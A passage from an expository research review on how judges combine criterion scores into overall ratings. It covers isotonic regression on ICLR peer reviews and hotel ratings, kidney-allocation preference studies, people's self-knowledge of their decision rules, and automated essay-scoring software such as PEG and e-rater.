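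The third theorem matters more in practice because it shows that a weighted sum can rank the criteria in the wrong order of importance. The example below follows the one in Kitch and Shah's proof, with names added for the criteria. Each criterion is either good (1) or poor (0), and the fitted sum has no constant term.

| Contribution | Presentation | Reviewer's rating | In the data? | Fitted sum |
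|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | yes | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no | 0.75 |

This reviewer gives some credit for a good contribution even if the paper is badly presented, but no credit for good presentation without a contribution. Regression instead assigns contribution a weight of 0.25 and presentation a weight of 0.75, and still fits every paper in the data perfectly. The mistake doesn't show up because nobody submitted a well-presented paper with no contribution.

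A more flexible model doesn't solve this problem. For a combination missing from the data, Kitch and Shah's own algorithm normally takes the midpoint of the values the isotonic assumption allows. Here that is 0.5, so presentation alone still appears worth more than contribution alone.

Flexibility does help when every combination occurs but some are much more common than others. Suppose a reviewer gives a 1 only when contribution and presentation are both good, and otherwise a 0, so that neither criterion matters more. If 10 papers are good on both, 30 only on contribution and 10 only on presentation, the weighted sum gives contribution a weight of 0.14 and presentation 0.43. The 30 papers that got a 0 despite a good contribution lower the weight on contribution. An isotonic model would recover this reviewer's rule exactly.

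### Isotonic regression with a pull towards a line

Isotonic regression finds the function with the smallest squared error among those that never decrease as scores rise. With one criterion, it averages the ratings of neighbouring score groups whenever the higher-scoring group has the lower average rating. If equal numbers of papers scored 2, 3 and 4 for soundness, and their average ratings were 5, 4 and 7, the fitted values would be 4.5, 4.5 and 7. With several criteria, a paper that scores at least as high as another on every criterion must have a fitted rating at least as high.

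This flexibility makes the method prone to fitting noise when reviews are scarce. Kitch and Shah therefore add a penalty for straying from a weighted sum. Their algorithm chooses an isotonic function f and a weighted sum g together, so as to minimise

(1/N) Σ [f(xⱼ) − yⱼ]² + λ · (1/K) Σ [f(x) − g(x)]²

The first sum runs over the N reviews, and the second over the K different combinations of criterion scores in the data. With λ = 0, the method is plain isotonic regression, and as λ grows, f approaches a straight weighted sum. The algorithm chooses λ by a form of cross-validation. It tries 20 values on three quarters of the reviews and keeps the one that best predicts the remaining quarter. It then refits on all the reviews.

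Kitch and Shah prove that when the true rule is a weighted sum, the algorithm's error is at most a modest multiple of ordinary regression's. For any other isotonic rule, the error shrinks towards zero as reviews accumulate, provided every combination of scores can occur. It may shrink slowly, because their upper bound on the error falls roughly as N to the power −1/d, where N is the number of reviews and d is the number of criteria. Halving the bound takes about 8 times as many reviews with three criteria and 64 times as many with six.

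### Simulated judges and hotel guests

Simulations can test whether the method recovers the judges' rule, because the researcher already knows it. Kitch and Shah simulated judges who combined two criteria in one of three ways: adding them, multiplying them, or using the lower of the two weighted scores. For judges who added, the algorithm did about as well as linear regression. For judges who used the lower score, linear regression's error was 1.2 times the algorithm's with 50 ratings and over 13 times with 1,000. The linear model stopped improving at about 400 ratings.

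They then applied the algorithm to 332,349 Tripadvisor ratings from 2019, in which guests gave one to five stars to their stay overall and to the hotel's value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. The algorithm's squared error on held-out ratings was 0.217, against 0.245 for linear regression. This means the two methods were typically off by 0.47 and 0.49 stars, a difference few people would notice.

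Most of this error comes from guests who gave the same six scores but different overall ratings, which no function of the scores can predict. Kitch and Shah therefore subtracted the lowest error that any isotonic function could reach on the held-out ratings. The remaining error was 0.013 for the algorithm, 69 percent lower than the 0.041 for linear regression. As with the clinicians' use of scatter, a small improvement in prediction came with a much better description of the rule.

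The fitted rule also captures a pattern that a weighted sum would have missed, in which one very bad aspect can spoil a stay but an excellent one does little to improve a mediocre stay. With the other scores held at three stars, raising service from one star to two made more difference than the same step for location or value, while going from four stars to five made almost none for any of them.

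### Human and language-model reviewers

Kitch and Shah also compared human reviews of ICLR 2024 papers with reviews of the same papers by two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70b, using about 27,800 reviews from each source. The best-fitting isotonic function from criterion scores to overall ratings left a squared error of 1.25 for the people, 1.14 for Llama and 0.32 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's overall ratings therefore followed its criterion scores much more closely than the people's or Llama's did.

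The mappings from criterion scores to ratings also differed. Applied to the criterion scores that people gave, GPT-4o's mapping and the human one typically produce ratings about 1 point apart on a scale from 1 to 10. For Llama, the typical difference is 2.3 points. This comparison only covers how the scores are combined, so GPT-4o could combine them much as people do and still disagree with people about which papers are sound. GPT-4o also used a narrower range of criterion scores, so part of its mapping is interpolated.

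### What predicts the ratings at ICLR 2026

The ICLR 2026 data were larger, with 75,859 reviews of 19,494 submissions. Kitch and Shah measured each criterion's importance by its Shapley value, which is how much adding the criterion reduces the prediction error, averaged over every possible order of adding the three criteria. Contribution accounted for 47 percent of the total reduction, followed by soundness and then presentation. These shares measure predictive power rather than weights, and criteria that rise and fall together split the credit.

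Reviewers weren't using a weighted sum. Cross-validation chose λ = 0, and the purely linear model had the worst held-out error of all the settings. When the other two scores were 1 or 2, one more point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 points. When they were 3 or 4, it raised the rating by about 1.2. (The hotel ratings had flattened out at the top instead.)

Kitch and Shah conclude that the criteria interact, so that a good contribution counts for more in a sound paper. But reviewers would produce a similar pattern if they added up the three scores and then gave all papers with low totals nearly the same rejection score. The result rules out the overall score being just a weighted sum, but it doesn't show whether the interaction comes from what reviewers value or from how they use the rating scale.

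They define the commensuration bias of a review as the distance between its overall rating and the rating the common mapping gives its criterion scores. The median bias was about 0.8 points, and 1 percent of reviews had a bias of more than 3 points. To estimate the effect on decisions, they assumed that the conference accepts the papers with the highest average ratings, up to its actual acceptance rate of 29 percent. Replacing every rating with the common mapping's rating changed nearly 16 percent of decisions, or about 3,000 papers.

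This is a large effect, but many papers are so close to the acceptance threshold that almost any change would reverse the decision. In the same simplified model, about 30 percent of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer of each paper changed their rating by one level. A common mapping also does not change reviewers' disagreements about the criterion scores. Reviewers disagree considerably overall. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) finds that pairs of ICLR 2023 reviewers' ratings of the same paper correlated at only 0.24 to 0.49, depending on how confident the reviewers were.

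### Judges with enough ratings to model separately

Calling the distance from the common mapping a bias assumes that the distance comes from reviewers' differing priorities. Fitting a separate mapping to each reviewer would test this, but reviewers write too few reviews for that. At IJCAI 2017, only 7 of 1,725 reviewers wrote more than eight.

An older study, Huang and White's *Policy Capturing Models for Multi-faceted Relevance Judgments* (2005), had far more ratings per judge. It modelled four graduate students who had assessed segments of recorded Holocaust testimonies for a search engine project. They gave each segment an overall score for relevance to a topic, and separate scores for five types of relevance, which the project called direct, indirect, context, comparison and pointer. Two students worked on a topic with 1,200 segments and two on a topic with 1,048. A weighted sum of the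 five scores explained between 77 and 90 percent of the variation in each judge's overall scores.

Direct relevance carried the most weight for all four judges, but they differed on the other criteria. Comparison ranked last for Judge 1 and second for Judge 2, although both assessed the same topic. The five scores were only weakly correlated (−0.37 at the strongest), so regression could separate their weights fairly well. This is better evidence of differing priorities than the ICLR figures, though it comes from only four people.

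The differences had little effect on prediction. Each pair of judges had discussed their scores and agreed on final ones. Huang and White applied Judge 1's weights to the agreed scores for the five aspects on seven topics that only other judges had assessed. The predictions correlated at 0.88 to 0.96 with those judges' agreed overall scores. Direct relevance dominated, so getting the order of the other four aspects wrong did little harm, as Dawes would have expected.

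### Scores that follow the verdict

All of these models treat the criterion scores as causes of the overall rating. But a reviewer may like a paper, decide to accept it and then choose the criterion scores to match. Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for an overall impression's influence on the ratings of separate qualities. *How do referees integrate evaluation criteria into their overall judgment?* (Hug, 2023) discusses a similar account by the sociologist Stefan Hirschauer, in which the reviewer has a spontaneous impression and rationalises it afterwards.

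A model can fit well and report sensible weights even if the criterion scores had no influence at all. Suppose a reviewer reaches a verdict v, with a variance of 1, and then writes down a contribution score c = v + e₁ and a presentation score p = v + e₂. The errors e₁ and e₂ are independent, with variances of 0.25 and 1. The best prediction of the verdict is

0.67c + 0.17p

This explains 83 percent of the variation and gives contribution four times the weight of presentation. But the criterion scores are consequences of the judgement, like the warm comment in the earlier example of a misleading input, so the weights measure how closely the reviewer matched each score to the verdict. Checking the isotonic assumption can't expose the problem, because a better verdict raises both scores and the assumption still holds.

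*A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (2018) reports a correlation of only 0.01 between reviewers' soundness scores and their overall recommendations at ACL 2017, a conference on language processing. Papers that reviewers recommended for a talk scored 0.9 points higher overall than those they recommended for a poster, but 0.25 points lower on soundness. This suggests that reviewers didn't adjust every score to fit their verdict. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reproduces the full list of correlations, which are highest for substance (0.59) and clarity (0.42) and lowest for originality (0.08) and soundness. A halo effect, in which reviewers' overall impressions influence their scores on individual criteria, could still have affected substance and clarity, the two criteria that seem to matter most.

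Evaluations of research teams point the other way. In *Reliability and Comparability of Peer Review Results* (2013), when a panel scored the teams, nearly every pair of criteria was significantly correlated, and each citation measure was related about equally to all of the criteria. A halo would produce that uniformity, but so would teams that were good or bad at everything. When different experts scored each team, the correlations were low, apparently because the experts used the scales differently. Such differences may also have lowered the correlations at ACL, where different people reviewed different papers. The relevance assessors provide clearer evidence against a strong halo, because their aspect scores were nearly unrelated or moved in opposite directions.

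Having reviewers think aloud could provide some evidence on the order of events. Vallée-Tourangeau, Wheelock and colleagues (2022) did this with 16 grant reviewers in *Peer reviewers’ dilemmas*, though they were studying the dilemmas reviewers faced rather than halo effects. A more decisive test would be an experiment in which some reviewers read a well-written version of a paper and others read a clumsy version with the same content. If the scores for contribution also differed, the reviewers' impression of the writing would have affected a criterion that should not depend on it.

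### What the form leaves out

Reviewers may also have reasons that the form doesn't ask about. Kitch and Shah acknowledge that a reviewer can depart from the common mapping for a valid reason of this kind, but their measure still counts the departure as bias. One such reason may be motivation, meaning how well a paper justifies the problem it tackles. ICLR's form has no score for motivation, though reviewers may count it under contribution. *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025) analyses the text of reviews from AI conferences and finds that what reviewers wrote about motivation was related to whether the paper was accepted. However, the study looked at the conferences' decisions rather than each reviewer's rating.

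The form can lose information even about the criteria it names. Each criterion has only four levels, so a 3 for contribution covers both papers that nearly earned a 4 and papers that nearly got a 2. Two reviewers with identical priorities could give the same three scores to papers of slightly different quality, then rate one 6 and the other 4. If the common mapping gives 5, each review appears to have a commensuration bias of 1 point, more than the median at ICLR 2026. Some of the 16 percent of decisions that would change may therefore be ones where the overall rating contained information that the common mapping would discard.

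Missing considerations can even undermine the isotonic assumption. Average ratings could fall as soundness rises, even if each reviewer always prefers a sounder paper, other things being equal. This could happen if the soundest papers tend to be cautious and reviewers also reward boldness, which the form doesn't record. Isotonic regression would then fit a flat line, making soundness appear not to matter.

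Kitch and Shah suggest adding the written reviews to the model's inputs, since so much of the variation in ratings remains unexplained. This would probably improve the predictions, and the text may mention reasons that the form doesn't ask about. But reviewers also write the text to justify their rating, so it can predict the rating very well without being a reliable record of what led to it.

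## People deciding who should get a kidney

Researchers who study kidney allocation invent the patients, so they know every cue and can vary each one independently, whereas conference organisers can't control which combinations of soundness and contribution appear in the papers they receive. The researchers can also ask the judges afterwards how they decided. The judges are members of the public recruited online, and no real patient's treatment depends on their answers.

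### Invented patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, wanted a principled way to break ties in a kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They asked 100 people which attributes an allocation policy should morally consider, and used the three most popular kinds of answers to describe eight hypothetical patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or was otherwise healthy. Another 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and chose who should get the kidney. They chose the young, healthy light drinker 94 percent of the time and the old heavy drinker with cancer in remission 6 percent of the time.

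Freedman and her co-authors fitted one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices and used the resulting scores to break ties in a simulated exchange. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order hardly changed who got a kidney, so only the ranking mattered for this purpose. But a single ranking hides disagreement between people. As *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out, an algorithm that uses these scores will always save the young, healthy light drinker over the young, healthy heavy drinker, whatever share of people would choose the opposite.

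Later studies fitted a separate model to each person. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave participants 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the first study, the patients differed in how many decades of life they would gain, their child dependants, their drinking before diagnosis and their past serious crimes. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, years on the waiting list, the hours they could work after the transplant, and obesity. Most pairs had random values for these features. Each person's model was a Bradley–Terry model in which a patient's score is a weighted sum of the features.

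Such models predict people's choices well. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted several kinds to the choices of 55 of these participants. On choices not used for training, a plain weighted sum was right 90 percent of the time in the first study and 89 percent in the second, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

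### When the same pair comes back

Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions on the screen and the order of the features shuffled. When the answer was obvious, people chose the same patient over 99 percent of the time. On the three controversial pairs in the second study, they departed from their own usual choice 12 to 14 percent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people analysed never changed an answer. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with eight cues and 404 people who completed at least three sessions, and found average departure rates of 6 to 20 percent, depending on the pair.

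These rates understate how often people change their answers. Someone who departs from their usual choice with probability q will give different answers on two occasions with probability 2q(1 − q). At a rate of 14 percent, the two answers will differ 24 percent of the time.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of these reversals. In the second study, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair of patients, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 on the others. They were also asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. Reversals were most common when the fitted model gave the two patients similar scores. Some people may have been indifferent between the two but had to pick one.

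The reversals limit how accurately any model can predict people's choices. Across the six repeated pairs in the second study, people made their usual choice 93 percent of the time, so no model that receives only the patients' features could be right more often than that on those pairs. If the random pairs were about equally hard, a model that is right 89 percent of the time is close to the highest accuracy possible.

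Inconsistency also affects the size of the weights. Suppose one person favours a patient with one more dependant 90 percent of the time, other things being equal, and another does so 75 percent of the time. Their weights on dependants are the logarithms of the odds, log 9 ≈ 2.20 and log 3 ≈ 1.10. The second person may care half as much about dependants, or may care just as much but be less consistent. If inconsistency shrinks all of a person's weights in the same proportion, the ratios between them are still right. Boerstler and colleagues rescaled each person's weights to the same length, which removes the effect of this shrinkage.

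Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often a person's models made the same prediction across all possible pairs. In the second study, models from two sessions agreed 80 percent of the time on average. Some disagreement is inevitable with only 60 choices per model, so they repeated the test with a simulated judge who always followed one fixed rule, and got 89 percent. More than half of the disagreement would have arisen even with a perfectly consistent judge. They took the rest as evidence that people change how they decide. However, a person with fixed criteria but some noise in their choices would also score below 89 percent.

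Models of different people agreed 73 percent of the time, only slightly less often than models of the same person trained on different single sessions. The true difference is probably larger, because the models of different people had learned from all of each person's sessions and were therefore less noisy than the single-session models.

The study of 404 people has somewhat better evidence of real change. Models fitted to a person's different sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which noise alone would not cause, though the correlation was only −0.12. People who answered the repeated pairs consistently came to rely more on their most important feature, either because their views had settled or because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues report that the weights of the 153 least stable people kept shifting, but their measure is a running total of the changes, so it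 would rise even if the changes were only estimation error. However, models of this group had error rates 16 percentage points higher than models of the most stable group.

### Twenty interviews

Choices alone don't show how someone reached an answer or why they changed it. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public online between January and July 2024. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for allocating kidneys. The interviewer asked which features of a patient should and should not count, then presented three pairs of patients and asked the participant to choose between the patients in each pair and explain why.

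In the first pair, the patients differed only on two features that the participant had just called relevant, one favouring each patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from Boerstler and colleagues' work, where many people had changed their answers to them. Participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other. They then rated how well each of five descriptions, from following their gut to adding up weights, matched their own strategy. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately before comparing their readings.

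Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. Three considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many. One of them explained that losing a parent would cause enormous suffering whether there was one child or two. Four counted time on the waiting list only when it was between five and ten years. The interviewers had told everyone that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, so this rule seems to have come partly from the briefing.

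Participants used other rules that a weighted sum can't express either. Some ignored small differences. One went by years of life gained and looked at dependants only if the years were close. Two thought dependants mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough to make that likely. The form didn't give the dependants' ages, so these participants had to guess them. Their guesses were hidden information, even though the researchers had invented every patient. Others came much closer to a weighted sum, giving each patient points for favourable features.

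Most interviewees gave high ratings to the description based on weights, and many chose it as the best match. But when asked for their weights, they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. While explaining their reasons, four changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant, so the interviews may have created some of the criteria they were meant to uncover.

The figure of 10 of 20 participants that Kitch and Shah cite as evidence against weighted sums is based on how people said they decided. Each person made only three choices, far too few to fit a model, so the interviews couldn't show whether the participants' choices followed the rules they described.

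### A threshold mistaken for a weight

Suppose a participant asks only whether a patient has any dependants, and treats having some as worth 10 extra years of life:

score = years gained + 10 if the patient has any dependants

The researcher invents patients who have 0, 1 or 2 dependants, in equal numbers, and would gain 0 to 25 years of life. A weighted sum has to give every dependant the same value. It predicts the most choices correctly when that value is 5 years, because two dependants are then worth 10 years, as they are to the participant. The table shows how many more years patient B must gain to be chosen over patient A.

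| A's dependants | B's dependants | Participant's rule | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The model undervalues the first dependant and gives some value to the second, which adds nothing under the participant's rule. The two rules disagree only when B's advantage in years falls between the two figures in a row. This happens in 14 percent of pairs in the first row and 18 percent in the second. Each row covers two ninths of all pairs, and the rules always agree when the patients have the same number of dependants. The model is therefore wrong in (2/9)(0.14 + 0.18) ≈ 7 percent of cases. Although it predicts the other 93 percent correctly, someone reading its weights would wrongly conclude that the participant values each dependant at five years of life.

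That weight also depends on the patients the researcher invented. If the patients had 0, 1, 2 or 3 dependants, the best value would drop to 3.3 years per dependant, even though the participant's rule would be the same. Varying the cues independently doesn't prevent this mistake, because the formula causes it, not a correlation between cues.

Cousins and colleagues tested a model that can give each feature its own curve, including one that rises in a single step. They first used a simulated judge who gave patients one point each for having any dependants, spending more than six years on the waiting list and gaining more life than the other patient, with some random noise. The flexible model predicted 76 percent of the choices and a weighted sum predicted 74 percent, but only the flexible model's curves showed the steps. The flexible model also found a similar pattern in one real participant,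 for whom having one dependant instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one. It predicted 78 percent of that person's choices, compared with 76 percent for the weighted sum.

Across all the real participants, the more flexible model was hardly better than the simpler one. Both were right 90 percent of the time in the first study, and in the second the flexible model was right 90 percent of the time and the simpler one 89 percent. The difference was larger for five simulated judges who followed rules that interviewees had described, at 89 percent against 85. Real people's choices may therefore have been closer to weighted sums than those rules were. The comparison is not decisive, because a judge's use of a threshold barely lowers the accuracy of a weighted-sum model when the feature has only three values, as dependants did in the first study.

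In another negative result, Boerstler and colleagues found that adding each patient's own feature values to the model, alongside the differences between patients, didn't improve the fit. This isn't evidence against thresholds, because a weighted sum of those values gives every dependant the same weight and so could not have captured a threshold.

### Asking people how they decided

The interviews are the main evidence for thresholds, so it matters whether people know how they decide. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that they often don't. In one of their experiments, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify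 Without Explaining* (2026) summarises their argument that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and may base their explanations on context and general beliefs about how decisions are made.

A participant in the kidney study who tended to pick the patient on the left might be equally unaware of it. Because the researchers shuffled the positions, this habit would not favour any feature, but it would look like inconsistency when a pair was repeated with the positions swapped. It could explain some of the measured reversals, and adding the patient's position to the model as a contextual variable would show how many.

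But the stockings are an extreme case. They were identical, so any quality the shoppers named as their reason had to be wrong. Participants in the kidney studies see a short list of features that do differ, and can consider them one at a time. Their explanations also need not be entirely made up. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* also describes a 2021 experiment on choice blindness, in which people may fail to notice that the choice they are explaining isn't the one they made. In that experiment, participants' reports reflected evidence from their own decision as well as the feedback they received.

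Comparisons of the weights people state with the weights fitted to their choices suggest that people partly know their own criteria. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), a study of whether language models can describe their own decisions, puts the highest correlation yet found in people at about 0.80. Errors in the fitted weights lower these correlations, which therefore understate people's self-knowledge. If the fitted weights had a reliability of 0.8, even perfect self-knowledge would give a correlation of only √0.8 ≈ 0.89. The errors are larger when there are few choices per person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of people rating AI responses, found that weights estimated from short histories were hard to reproduce.

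In the larger kidney study, people who completed all five sessions scored each feature's influence on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. The scores differed most from the fitted importances among people who answered most consistently. Keswani and colleagues think that they relied on very few features but reported more. That would fit Nisbett and Wilson's account, but the scale may also explain the difference. Someone who gives their main feature a 3 can't give a minor one less than a 1 without calling it irrelevant, so the minor feature appears to matter at least a third as much. Participants also ranked the features, which avoids this problem, and the gap between stated and fitted ranks was about the same for consistent and inconsistent people.

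Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask people to recognise their own fitted weights among several sets. Reilly and Doherty's participants could often do this, but it may take very little self-knowledge. Someone who knows only that they ignore criminal records can rule out every set that penalises a criminal record. And if all the options are sets of weights, choosing the right one can't show whether the person uses a threshold.

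People's accounts therefore seem more useful for learning the form of a rule, and fitted models for estimating how much each feature counts. Many interviewees also mixed up how they had decided with the policy they would recommend, so their accounts may not describe their actual choices. This makes the accounts less reliable as a record of decisions, but a hospital that wanted to follow people's considered views might prefer the recommendations.

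Researchers can use invented patients to check a person's account directly. If someone says it makes no difference whether a patient has one dependant or two, a researcher can show them pairs in which patient A has two dependants and patient B has one but would gain three more years of life. If the account is right, they will usually choose B, while the weighted sum in the example predicts A. The interviewers couldn't do this with only three pairs per person. The larger study had hundreds of choices from each person who finished, but it compared the accounts with a single importance figure per feature, which can't represent a threshold.

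## Essay graders and essay-scoring software

Researchers could describe an invented kidney patient with a short list of cues, which was all the judge saw. Essays don't come with such a list, so although a computer can receive every word the grader read, someone has to decide what it should measure. Most of the qualities graders value are hard to measure.

Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade (PEG) at the University of Connecticut in December 1964 and coined the words "trin" and "prox". *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* uses "trin" for a quality of intrinsic interest to the grader, such as apt word choice. A "prox" is something a computer can measure that approximates a trin or correlates with it, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Later writers mostly call it a proxy. Page also distinguished simulating a grader's ratings, by whatever method,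 from analysing what is truly good about the essay, and he chose to begin with simulation.

### Thirty proxes

In Page's first trial, at least four teachers rated the overall quality of each of 272 essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 proxes in each essay. Multiple regression then found the weights that best predicted the teachers' ratings, as in policy capturing. The table shows seven of the 30 proxes.

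| Prox | Correlation with teachers' ratings | Weight in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Words on a list of common words | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| Commas | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Length of essay | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | −0.12 | 0.06 |

The weighted sum of all 30 measures had a correlation of 0.71 with the teachers' combined ratings. Page then fitted weights to 138 essays and used those weights to grade 138 essays by other pupils. In a table titled "Which One is the Computer?", he compared the computer's grades with those of four teachers. The correlations between pairs of judges, counting the computer as one, ranged from 0.44 to 0.61.

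The weights are a poor guide to what the teachers valued. Presumably none of them graded by the variation in word length, but it correlated most highly with their ratings. The use of common words had a strong negative correlation with the ratings but almost no weight, probably because word length already provided most of the same information. Someone who looked only at that weight might conclude that the teachers hardly cared about word choice.

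Some proxes may have measured the pupil more than the essay. The average word length in a pupil's essay correlated at 0.62 with the average in another essay the same pupil wrote about a month later. A pupil with a large vocabulary who wrote one bad essay would therefore probably still have got some credit for long words.

In 1966 Page had 32 English teachers score 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay. The same 30 proxes, weighted separately for each trait, predicted creativity better than mechanics (spelling, punctuation and the like), although critics had told Page that a computer might grade mechanics but never creativity. Allowing for the unreliability of the teachers' scores, he estimated the correlations at 0.78 for creativity and 0.69 for mechanics. But none of the proxes measures originality. Perhaps the pupils whom teachers found creative also tended to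 use longer words, or perhaps the teachers' overall impressions affected all five scores, as may happen with conference reviewers.

Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order. Shuffling the words within every sentence would have made an essay unreadable but left most of the 30 measures unchanged.

### Feature-based engines and their thresholds

Later programs measured more features, some of them closer to what graders are told to look for. *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Bennett and Ben-Simon, 2005) describes four commercial systems: a revised PEG, IntelliMetric, the Intelligent Essay Assessor and e-rater. IntelliMetric extracted about 400 features and kept the best predictors for each essay question. The Intelligent Essay Assessor concentrated on content. It used statistics on which words tend to occur together to compare each essay with others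 that graders had already scored.

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, built e-rater. The first version extracted 50 to 60 features and usually kept 8 to 12 for each question. It counted words such as "could" and "might", looked for phrases such as "in conclusion" that mark a step in an argument, and compared the essay's vocabulary with that of graded essays. The program selected features separately for each question, so what counted as good writing could change from one question to the next. A 2003 version used the same 12 features for every question. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, say that the weights given to these features can come entirely from expert judgement.

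Developers justified these systems mainly by their agreement with graders. In one study that Bennett and Ben-Simon list, PEG's scores on GRE essays correlated at 0.74 to 0.75 with a grader's, and two graders' scores correlated at 0.75 with each other. In 2012, ETS researchers published guidelines that set thresholds for this kind of comparison. As Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, the guidelines set a minimum quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70 between software and graders, the level at which the software accounts for about half the variance in the graders' scores. This kappa should also be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two graders, and the software's average score should differ from the graders' by no more than 0.15 standard deviations.

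Software that relies entirely on proxies could meet all three thresholds. The guidelines also call for checking whether the features correspond to what the test is meant to measure, and whether the software's scores relate to other measures of writing as graders' scores do. But Wilkens and colleagues complain that most research reports only kappa, usually on the ASAP essays. Uto's ceilings show that agreement between two graders is too low a benchmark when the graders are noisy.

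In *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000) compared human and automated scores with other measures for about 900 prospective graduate students. Each student had written two GRE essays and supplied coursework samples, which trained readers graded. The table shows how closely each way of scoring the GRE essays matched those grades and the students' reported grades in courses that required a lot of writing.

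| Who scored the GRE essays | Correlation with coursework samples | Correlation with course grades |
|---|---|---|
| e-rater | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| One reader | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| One reader and e-rater | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two readers | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Adding e-rater to one reader improved predictions of course grades almost as much as adding a second reader did. It helped much less with the coursework samples, which suggests that readers were responding to something in the writing that e-rater didn't measure. E-rater had about half the usual number of training essays per question, which may explain part of the gap. The readers of the GRE essays and the readers of the coursework may also have shared habits that have nothing to do with good writing. Powers and colleagues raise the same possibility about graders and software, and suggest that both might reward an irrelevant feature such as essay length.

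### Weights from writing experts

Bennett and Ben-Simon asked what would happen if writing experts chose the weights instead of a regression. They used two essays by each of 1,255 American eighth-graders, one informative and one persuasive. E-rater's 12 features fell into five groups, and two committees of five experts divided 100 points among them. The experts first did this knowing only the names of the groups. They then learned what the software actually measured and revised their weights. Committee 1 also saw the software's usual weights before deciding, while Committee 2 did not. These are the weights for the informative essay:

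| Group of features | Software | Committee 1, first | Committee 1, final | Committee 2, first | Committee 2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 43 | 13 | 25 | 16 | 23 |
| Organisation and development | 14 | 37 | 24 | 36 | 29 |
| Vocabulary related to the topic | 6 | 28 | 19 | 35 | 40 |
| Word complexity | 8 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| Length | 30 | 11 | 19 | 4 | 2 |

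The committees' first weights differed from each other by about 4 points on average, but from the software's by about 20. Only the software's weights for the first four groups came from a regression, although Bennett and Ben-Simon call its weights empirical. ETS had fixed the weight on length at 30 percent to keep length from having too much influence, so an unrestricted regression might well have given length more weight.

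Both committees also lowered the weight they gave organisation once they learned how e-rater measured it. The program checked for an introduction, three main ideas and a conclusion, and the experts feared this would encourage formulaic writing. They also objected that it treated repetition and short sentences as errors of style, which would penalise Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech and Hemingway. Their final weights therefore reflect both how much they valued each quality and how well they thought the software measured it.

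Bennett and Ben-Simon then scored 1,005 pupils' essays with each set of weights. In each cell below, the first figure is for the informative essay and the second for the persuasive one.

| Scores from | Correlation with a grader | Exact agreement with that grader | Correlation with essay length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's weights | 0.67 / 0.72 | 41% / 50% | 0.81 / 0.84 |
| Committee 1's weights | 0.66 / 0.73 | 39% / 44% | 0.87 / 0.87 |
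| Committee 2's weights | 0.59 / 0.68 | 35% / 37% | 0.73 / 0.76 |
| The grader | – | – | 0.57 / 0.66 |

Committee 1 changed the weights substantially, but the correlation with the grader stayed almost the same. Committee 2 gave almost no weight to length and several times the software's weight to topic vocabulary, yet the correlation fell by only 0.08 on one essay and 0.04 on the other. Dawes would have expected this, because the features overlap and all the weights have the right sign. Exact agreement fell further, partly because Committee 2's weights produced lower scores on average, which would be easy to correct.

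The weight on a feature can be a misleading guide to how closely scores follow that feature. Committee 1 reduced the weight on length from 30 to 19, but its scores followed length more closely than the software's did. It had given more weight to the number of sections in an essay and to their average length, which multiply to give the essay's length. All three versions followed length more closely than the grader did.

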